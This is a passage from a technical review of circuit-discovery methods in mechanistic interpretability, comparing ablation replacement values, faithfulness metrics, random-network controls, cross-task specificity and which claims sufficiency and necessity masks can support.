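At 1,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, the best circuit's divergence was 32% lower under optimal ablation than with corrupted-prompt values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with values from random prompts. The choice of replacement value also changed how much better the learned circuits were than those researchers had found by hand. With the other replacement values, mask training produced circuits with fewer edges than the hand-built one and a divergence 84–85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a divergence only 29% lower. On the task of completing a date with a later year, the reductions were 70–84% with the other values and 42% under optimal ablation.

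Li and Janson conclude that the hand-built circuits were close to the best for their size and that spoofing had made them look poor. This is plausible, since the people who built them had studied the mechanism in detail. The conclusion also suggests that some of a trained mask's advantage under the older methods comes from avoiding the most misleading replacement values.

However, the fitted constants are additional trained parameters. They can't encode differences between prompts, but they can supply any information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that the next word is a name. A circuit with fitted constants may therefore leave out components that the model needs to establish that context.

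If a necessity mask were trained with optimal ablation, the mask would be raising the target loss while the constants lowered it. A simpler check is to train the mask first, freeze it, and then fit constants for the removed components. If the behaviour returns, the original damage was largely due to spoofing. The target examples must have varied answers, because otherwise the constants could supply the one right answer.

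### One circuit, many scores

Other choices besides replacement values affect a circuit's score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested the Mary-and-John circuit with several variations. Wang and colleagues had specified which connections between heads belonged to the circuit, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. The isolated circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

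Ablating heads leaves every connection between the remaining heads in place, including connections that aren't in the circuit. Ablating all the edges outside the circuit instead raised the median score to well over 100%, presumably because some of the extra connections had been pushing the output away from the right name. This version was the closest to what Wang and colleagues had proposed, and it matched the full model less well than you would expect from the 87%.

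Other choices also had consistent effects:

- Values from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than means over those prompts, although for edges the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions outside the circuit's specification.
- Using more prompts to compute the means raised the score.
- Sentences that repeat the first name scored higher than those that repeat the second.

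The score even depended on whether the percentages were calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. On the real data, averaging the percentages also gave a substantially higher score. Scores on individual prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

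The researchers found similar problems in a circuit that completes Python docstrings in a four-layer model. The circuit did much better when edges were ablated with mean values than with values from corrupted prompts. Its creators had ablated heads, using corrupted-prompt values. Ablating edges with either kind of value could have changed their confidence in the circuit.

Scores far from 1 also occur in circuits of finer components. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Including more components brought the score closer to 1, but not steadily.

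Some of these variations measure different things, rather than the same thing with different amounts of error. For example, in the Tracr model that tracks the fraction of x's in a sequence, one edge carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing that edge's value with one from another prompt changes nothing, while replacing it with zero breaks the model. The edge is therefore part of the circuit under zero ablation but not under corrupted-prompt ablation.

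An earlier evaluation had used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer for three search methods that used corrupted-prompt values, including Subnetwork Probing, which learns a mask. All three appeared to fail. When the researchers instead used the circuit that was correct for the replacement values and had every method search over edges, all three recovered it perfectly. They advise testing edges if the circuit consists of edges, testing specific positions if it specifies them, and choosing the replacement value according to what should count as part of the task.

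### What later studies have adopted

Optimal ablation hasn't replaced the older methods. *MIB* fits constants this way, but *Circuit Condensation* and *Matryoshka attribution*, both from 2026, use values from corrupted prompts. Elhelo and colleagues and *Through the Looking Glass* set components to zero.

A less demanding precaution is to repeat the experiment with a second replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) mentions optimal ablation as an alternative but uses zeros for its main results and means as a check. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits of individual neurons.

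This is reassuring about those circuits, but less so about necessity masks. Li and Subramani chose their components before ablating them, so their selection didn't favor components where zeroing has an unusually strong effect. Training a necessity mask with zeros does favor such components, so testing the mask with means is a stricter check, just as testing on new prompts is stricter than testing on training prompts. But a mask can fail this check without any spoofing if the model needs a component's average output, which zeroing removes and mean ablation preserves.

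### Masks can create abilities

A mask can also succeed by creating an ability that the network didn't have. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) showed this by deriving masks from the ordinary training of a network, then applying them to the network's original random, untrained weights. The masked networks correctly classified 80% of handwritten digits and 24% of the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Guessing would give about 10% on each.

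Training the mask directly worked better. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that earlier learned masks had reached 65.4% on CIFAR-10 and that its own method was the first to match a dense network's performance. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used masks over a network with fixed random weights to learn thousands of tasks. *Slot Machines* (2021) describes a conjecture that explains such results: a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs as well as a trained network with the same number of parameters.

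These results show that removing connections can be enough to learn a task from scratch. This weakens an argument from *Circuit Breaking*, in which Li, Davies and Nadeau expected masks to memorise less than fine-tuning does because a mask can only remove connections. How much this matters depends on the number of switches in the mask. A mask over GPT-2 small's heads has 144, whereas a mask over weights can have tens of millions, so the concern is greatest for weight-masking methods such as DiscoGP and knowledge-critical subnetworks.

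### The random-network control

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether their masks revealed something already in the model or created it. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images or sentences. In one task, three of the images showed a shape that was both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. They wanted to know whether the network checked "inside" and "touching" separately.

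They trained a mask over the weights to keep only the ability to judge one property, such as "inside", with as few weights as possible. They then ran two tests:

1. Run the selected weights alone. If the network checks the properties separately, they should do well when the odd image fails on "inside" and badly when it fails on "touching".
2. Remove the selected weights and run the rest. The pattern should reverse.

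Most results fitted these predictions. As a control, Lepori and colleagues repeated the procedure on untrained networks with the same masking settings. They also found subnetworks there that were more accurate on the chosen property than on the other. But removing these subnetworks had a different effect than it did in trained networks. The untrained image networks fell to chance on both properties, and the untrained language networks often did better on the chosen property than on the other, the opposite of the prediction.

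The table counts how many combinations of task and property gave results significantly different from the untrained control, at the 5% level.

| Network | Selected weights alone | Network without them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (images) | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| BERT-Small (sentences) | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

For images, the sufficiency test never distinguished a trained network from an untrained one, while the removal test did half the time. The samples were small, with three networks per task and three masks per network. The masking settings were also chosen for the trained networks, which may have disadvantaged the untrained ones. Even so, a mask that performs a task well in isolation is weak evidence that the full network performs it the same way.

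Passing this control doesn't rule out that the result comes from the method. A trained network contains many useful parts, and a mask could combine them in a way the network never does, even if it could do nothing useful with random weights. The removal test helps here too, because there is no particular reason to expect the intact network to depend on a mechanism that the mask assembled.

### Held-out prompts and matched random masks

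Testing a mask on prompts it wasn't trained on detects memorisation. It can't show whether the mask discovered a mechanism or created one, because a created mechanism may also generalise. The 80% accuracy on handwritten digits, for example, was measured on test images.

Random masks of the same size show how much damage any removal of that size would do. They have to match the circuit in the type of component as well as the number. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks make up about 4% of all attention heads and MLP blocks but up to 41% of a circuit, according to Li and Subramani. A random set matched only for size would consist almost entirely of heads, so the comparison would mainly show that removing an MLP block does more damage than removing a head.

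Li and Subramani therefore match both number and type, and draw the random set from outside the circuit. With $\text{acc}(M)$ for accuracy after removing the set $M$, and $R$ for the random set matched to circuit $S$, their measure of necessity is

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(R)-\text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit whose removal does no more damage than removing the random set scores zero.

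A large circuit can leave too few components outside it to form a random set of the same composition for comparison. One of the two ranking methods that Li and Subramani used put almost every MLP block in the circuit for addition, about 24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The necessity scores for these circuits are therefore hard to interpret.

### Circuits that matter for every task

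A circuit can pass the matched control and still fail to explain one task in particular, because other tasks may need it just as much. Li and Subramani tested for this with six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, Mary-and-John sentences, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy school science questions, and challenging school science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B.

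They ranked components by attribution scores rather than training masks. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) multiplies the difference between a component's clean and corrupted outputs by an average gradient. Relevance patching (RelP) changes how the gradient passes backwards through the model, to approximate real ablations better. The procedure had three steps:

1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, take the top 10% of components as that prompt's circuit $C_i$.
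2. Form the task's circuit $S$ from the components that appear in at least half of the prompt circuits.
3. Set the outputs of $S$ to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other prompts.

Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, $|S\cap C_i|/|C_i|$. The specificity gap compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the other tasks' circuits. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the accuracy that task $A$ loses when the researchers remove task $B$'s circuit, then

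$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \operatorname*{mean}_{B\neq A}\,\Delta_A^B$$

| Components | Ranking | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were similar from prompt to prompt, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across prompts for the same task.

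The near-zero gap for EAP-IG is less surprising because its circuits contain most of the model's MLP blocks, and a model without those will probably fail at any task. The neuron circuits were also a far smaller part of the model, averaging 2,242 of 239,616 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, or about 1%. Some of the difference in specificity may therefore come from how much the researchers removed.

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, a circuit's contents depended more on the ranking method than on the task. Circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56%.

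Li and Subramani also removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Removing them generally damaged other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception. When its components were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy, while the other tasks lost 25%.

The Mary-and-John task shows how a shared circuit can miss the mechanism. Removing the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as combinations of many rarely active directions. Removing the 256 features that most prompts shared also did no harm, but removing each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select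 the name vary from prompt to prompt.

### What carries over to trained masks

Attribution scores rank components only by their effect on one task. A sufficiency mask also ignores other tasks, so removing the components it keeps could easily do the same general damage. The same applies to a necessity mask trained without a term for other data, such as Subnet.

Training a necessity mask to protect other data selects for the specificity that these circuits lacked, so their gap of 0.7 points doesn't estimate what such a mask can achieve. For example, the masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained did little damage to other facts or formats. The type of component still limits what training can do. Bayazit and colleagues found that their masks over whole neurons were less specific than their masks over weights.

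The cross-task test works for any mask. It needs masks for several tasks, and it can detect damage to tasks that the protective term did not cover.

A single mask trained on a whole dataset is the same on every prompt, so its consistency has to be measured another way, such as by training several masks from different random starts and comparing them. Lepori and colleagues did this for one image network. For the property "inside", three masks shared at least 96% of their combined weights in every layer. For a property based on the number of shapes, they shared between 13% and 52%. The same method on the same network can therefore produce a nearly unique mask for one behaviour and a fairly arbitrary one for another.

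## Which claims can each kind of mask support?

Even a mask that passes these controls supports only some of the claims researchers make about circuits. In a pilot study for *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the methods justified. Joshi and colleagues attribute this more to unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable results.

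Six claims about circuits sound similar but need different evidence.

| Claim | What supports it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| These components can produce the behaviour | A sufficiency mask, tested in isolation on new prompts | They fail in isolation, in a test that some other set passes |
| The intact model produces it through them | Sufficiency plus a completeness test | The circuit and the full model respond differently to losing the same components |
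| The model has no other route | A circuit with no spare members, each of which is essential to the full model | The behaviour survives the loss of one member |
| Removing them will remove the behaviour | A necessity mask, tested on new prompts and with a second replacement value | The behaviour survives the removal |
| This component is essential | Ablating it alone in the intact model | The behaviour survives without it |
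| This component is not involved | No effect when removed, whatever else is missing | An effect in the intact model or after some other removal |

### What a sufficiency mask leaves open

A sufficiency mask directly supports the claim that its components can produce the behaviour in isolation, at least with the replacement values used. If they fail to produce it, the result is harder to interpret, because some replacement values make every circuit fail.

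In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how models with 3 to 4 billion parameters learn invented labels from examples in the prompt, such as "foo" for pleasant sentences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. In Qwen3-4B, they kept 67 attention heads and replaced the output of all the others at the position where the model answers. When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79. It fell about as far when they kept 67 random heads (−0.83) or no heads (−0.82), so the test couldn't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. When the replacement values came from similar prompts, a circuit of 79 heads lost 0.47 of the margin, compared with 0.98 for random heads.

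Whether the intact model uses the circuit is a separate question. In the exclusive-or network that Hadad and colleagues built, part 1 is sufficient alone. Parts 2 and 4 are also sufficient together, because part 2 outputs the first input bit, part 4 outputs the exclusive-or of both bits, and combining these outputs gives the second bit. The two circuits share no parts and compute the answer differently.

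The smallest sufficiency mask for this network keeps only part 1 and leaves out four essential parts. Parts 3 and 5 duplicate parts 2 and 4 and cancel them in the full network, so removing any one of the four makes the network give wrong answers. The R, P and B example shows the same problem without interference, since the mask drops B although B can replace P. A component that a sufficiency mask leaves out may therefore still be involved.

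A sufficiency mask also cannot show that the model has no other route, because the penalty on kept components rewards dropping a second route. Removing the finished circuit from the model can rule out only routes that share no components with it, and another route may share some, as {R, B} shares R with {R, P}.

A stricter test starts from a circuit that stops being sufficient if it loses any member. Researchers then remove each member in turn from the full model, so the test needs only one removal per member. If every removal destroys the behaviour, every member is essential. Without interference, every sufficient set contains all the essential components, so any other sufficient set is this circuit with extra components added. The circuit {R, P} fails the test because the full model still shows the behaviour without P.

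### What a necessity mask leaves open

A necessity mask directly supports the claim that removing its components will remove the behaviour. Joshi and colleagues warn that an average effect over many prompts doesn't establish what would have happened on a particular one. Researchers can check individual cases more easily when studying neural networks than in most sciences, because they can run the same prompt with and without the components. They still have to specify which values replace the removed components and which other components are allowed to change in response.

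A necessity mask can't show that its components compute the behaviour. The smallest cut in the R, P and B example is R alone, which scores zero in isolation because it has no signal to read. A cut may also contain only a late output step, like the ten MLP blocks that Davies and colleagues found before they added a second condition.

A necessity mask may select only an early component that many behaviours share. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the Mary-and-John task after they removed any single MLP block except the first, so the mask might select the first block. But every later layer can use that block's output, so the drop in performance from removing it doesn't show that the block determines which name the model predicts.

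Running the cut alone tests whether it can produce the behaviour. Measuring the damage to other tasks, as in the specificity tests described earlier, helps detect a shared input.

### Single components

Neither kind of mask shows that a particular component is essential. A sufficiency mask may keep a component even though another would work equally well, and a necessity mask may remove a component whose loss breaks the behavior only when others are removed too. Ablating the component alone in the intact model tests directly whether it is essential.

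Gao and Gao found that removing a group of heads can change the margin far more than removing any one of them. In Qwen3-4B, they identified 20 heads that read the labels of matching examples. Removing all 20 lowered the margin by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads barely changed it. Removing any one of the 20 lowered it by at most 0.09. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of 288 heads changed the margin by at most 0.12, but removing 24 that favour the wrong label raised it by 1.90.

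Gao and Gao's measurements suggest that these results occur because the group's members add different contributions and no member is essential, although backups could produce the same results. No head in Qwen added more than 0.2 directly to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 needs contributions from at least seven heads. The readers also weren't interchangeable. Removing 17 of them lowered the margin by 0.89 on one set of labels. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of the loss on that set and almost none on another.

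The claim that a component is not involved is the hardest to support. Absence from a necessity mask is no better evidence than absence from a sufficiency mask, since the cut {R} leaves out both P and B. A component with no effect in the intact model may be a dormant backup, so researchers also have to remove other components and test it again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* searched again after a removal, which covers one such case. Covering every case would require removing each combination of other components in turn, so in practice researchers can make this claim only about the combinations they have tried.

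### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed two criteria that address these gaps. As before, $F(K)$ is the score when the network keeps only the components in $K$, and $V$ is the set of all components. Their strict definition of completeness, introduced earlier, requires a small incompleteness score for every subset $K$ of the circuit $C$:

$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = \big|F(C \setminus K) - F(V \setminus K)\big|$$

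Two choices of $K$ give familiar tests. When $K$ is empty, the formula compares the circuit with the intact model. When $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the model without the circuit to a fully ablated network, which is the ordinary removal test. Choosing only part of the circuit as $K$ can detect backups. For example, the circuit {R, P} has an incompleteness score of 3.0 when $K$ = {P}.

Completeness doesn't prevent researchers from padding a circuit with irrelevant components. The second criterion, minimality, requires that for every component $v$ in $C$ there is some set $K$ of other members for which

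$$\big|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\big|$$

is large. In the circuit {R, P, B}, removing B alone changes the score by only 0.2. But with $K$ = {P}, removing B changes it from 3.0 to zero, so B belongs in the circuit. An irrelevant component scores zero for every $K$. Minimality in this sense doesn't make a component essential, because the score may be large only after other components have gone.

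Both criteria require a search because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test individually. To test the completeness of their GPT-2 circuit, Wang and colleagues tried ten random subsets, each class of heads, and ten sets from a greedy search for the largest gap. Only the greedy search found the large gaps mentioned earlier, and its sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The greedy search also found similarly large gaps for the smaller circuit without backups. A good completeness score is therefore stronger evidence when the search for large gaps is more thorough.

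For every component, Wang and colleagues found a set $K$ that gave a minimality score of at least 1% of the original logit difference. This test is easy to pass, especially since they could choose a different $K$ for each component. Gao and Gao removed heads one at a time but did not run this conditional test, so their results don't show which heads in their circuit are unnecessary.

### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

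Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests, none of which requires a search over subsets. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should score higher than the full model on about half the examples and lower on the other half. The tolerance was 10 percentage points either way.
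- **Independence.** After the researchers remove the circuit, the model's scores across examples should be statistically independent of the intact model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an irrelevant edge would. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

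They tested six circuits. Two were Tracr circuits, whose mechanisms are known. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern, and the docstring circuit came from small transformers. The other two came from GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of x's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr, reversing a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
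| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit. Shi and colleagues did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a fault.

Some failures may also be less serious than they look. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that scores 0.01 lower on every example fails, while one that scores 3 higher on half of them and 3 lower on the rest passes. A model without its circuit could get every answer wrong and still fail the independence test if its scores are lowest on the same examples where the intact model's scores are lowest.

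The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can count a backup's edge as unnecessary. That may partly explain why the Mary-and-John circuit failed it but met Wang and colleagues' own criterion. But some edges may be superfluous. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of that circuit's edges, and about half of the later-year circuit's, with little effect on how closely the circuit matched the model.

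Two more flexible tests compare the circuit with 100 random ones. To pass the sufficiency test, the circuit has to match the full model more closely than at least 90% of the random circuits do. The two GPT-2 circuits passed even against random circuits 90% of the model's size, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits 30% of its size. So all four are far better than chance, even though none passed the equivalence test.

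A circuit passes the test for partial necessity if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the docstring circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model. When the values on removed edges were replaced with values from a corrupted prompt, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This did not happen when they were set to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it.

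### Choosing between circuits that tie

Several circuits can pass the same test perfectly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, then tested every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no errors when run on their own. Choosing the smallest didn't settle which was right, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

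Swapping values between a clean and a corrupted run gives four tests that may separate such circuits:

| Test | Run starts from | Values written in | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted input | The circuit's clean values | Behaviour returns |
| Necessity | Clean input | The circuit's corrupted values | Behaviour disappears |
| Completeness | Corrupted input | Clean values of everything else | Behaviour stays absent |
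| Independence | Clean input | Corrupted values of everything else | Behaviour survives |

Completeness and independence mean something different here than they do in the work of Wang and colleagues and of Shi and colleagues. The sufficiency test is restoration and the independence test is isolation, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, so the circuit has to compute its own values in the independence test but not in the sufficiency test. It also has to compute them in the completeness test but not in the necessity test.

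In a 2026 experiment on a small exclusive-or network, several subcircuits scored perfectly for sufficiency and several for necessity. Only one scored highest for completeness, and it also scored highest for independence, but different ways of connecting its neurons scored equally well. The experiment covers only one toy network, but it suggests that researchers comparing circuits should include tests in which the circuit has to compute its own values.

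### Explaining a behaviour and removing one

To explain a behaviour, researchers should start with a sufficiency mask, because it has to keep a complete path from input to output, whereas a necessity mask may return a single bottleneck. They can then use a completeness test to check whether the model depends on the circuit in the way the explanation implies. An explanation that also covers what happens after damage needs to include the backups, which a necessity mask or a conditional search can find.

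A necessity mask is the better choice for removing a behaviour by editing the model, provided the mask is trained with a loss term that preserves the model's behaviour on other data. The edit doesn't have to include the whole mechanism, and it doesn't matter if removing a different set of components would have worked equally well. Removing the components in a sufficiency mask is riskier, because the behaviour may survive through a route that the mask left out, and other behaviours may need the removed components.

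An edit also has to work beyond the prompts used to train the mask. Joshi and colleagues cite edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the prompt. They argue that editing knowledge requires identifying the individual elements that hold it, while steering a model's behaviour may require only the group of directions that contains the relevant concept. Researchers therefore need to test a necessity mask on paraphrases, other question formats and step-by-step reasoning before claiming that the behaviour is gone.

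### When sufficiency is enough

Requiring both necessity and sufficiency may be too strict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, notes that strict necessity and sufficiency are often hard to achieve because many behaviours depend on distributed representations and redundant pathways. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict or control the model. On this view, a sufficiency mask is enough when the aim is a compact working description.

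Wang and colleagues' circuit gives this reply some support. It detects which name appears twice, so they predicted that repeating the other name too would confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. Inserting a sentence that repeated John's name instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The circuit led to a correct prediction even though it had failed the hardest completeness test. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without it.

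Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one set of prompts justifies a broader conclusion only if the evidence rules out other explanations that fit those prompts but would fail elsewhere. This is a good objection to using a sufficiency mask to predict how a model will behave after an edit or on very different prompts. It matters less if the claim is only that a small set of components reproduces the model's answers on prompts like those tested. {R, P} is a good description for that claim, even though it wrongly implies that removing P from the full model would destroy the behaviour.
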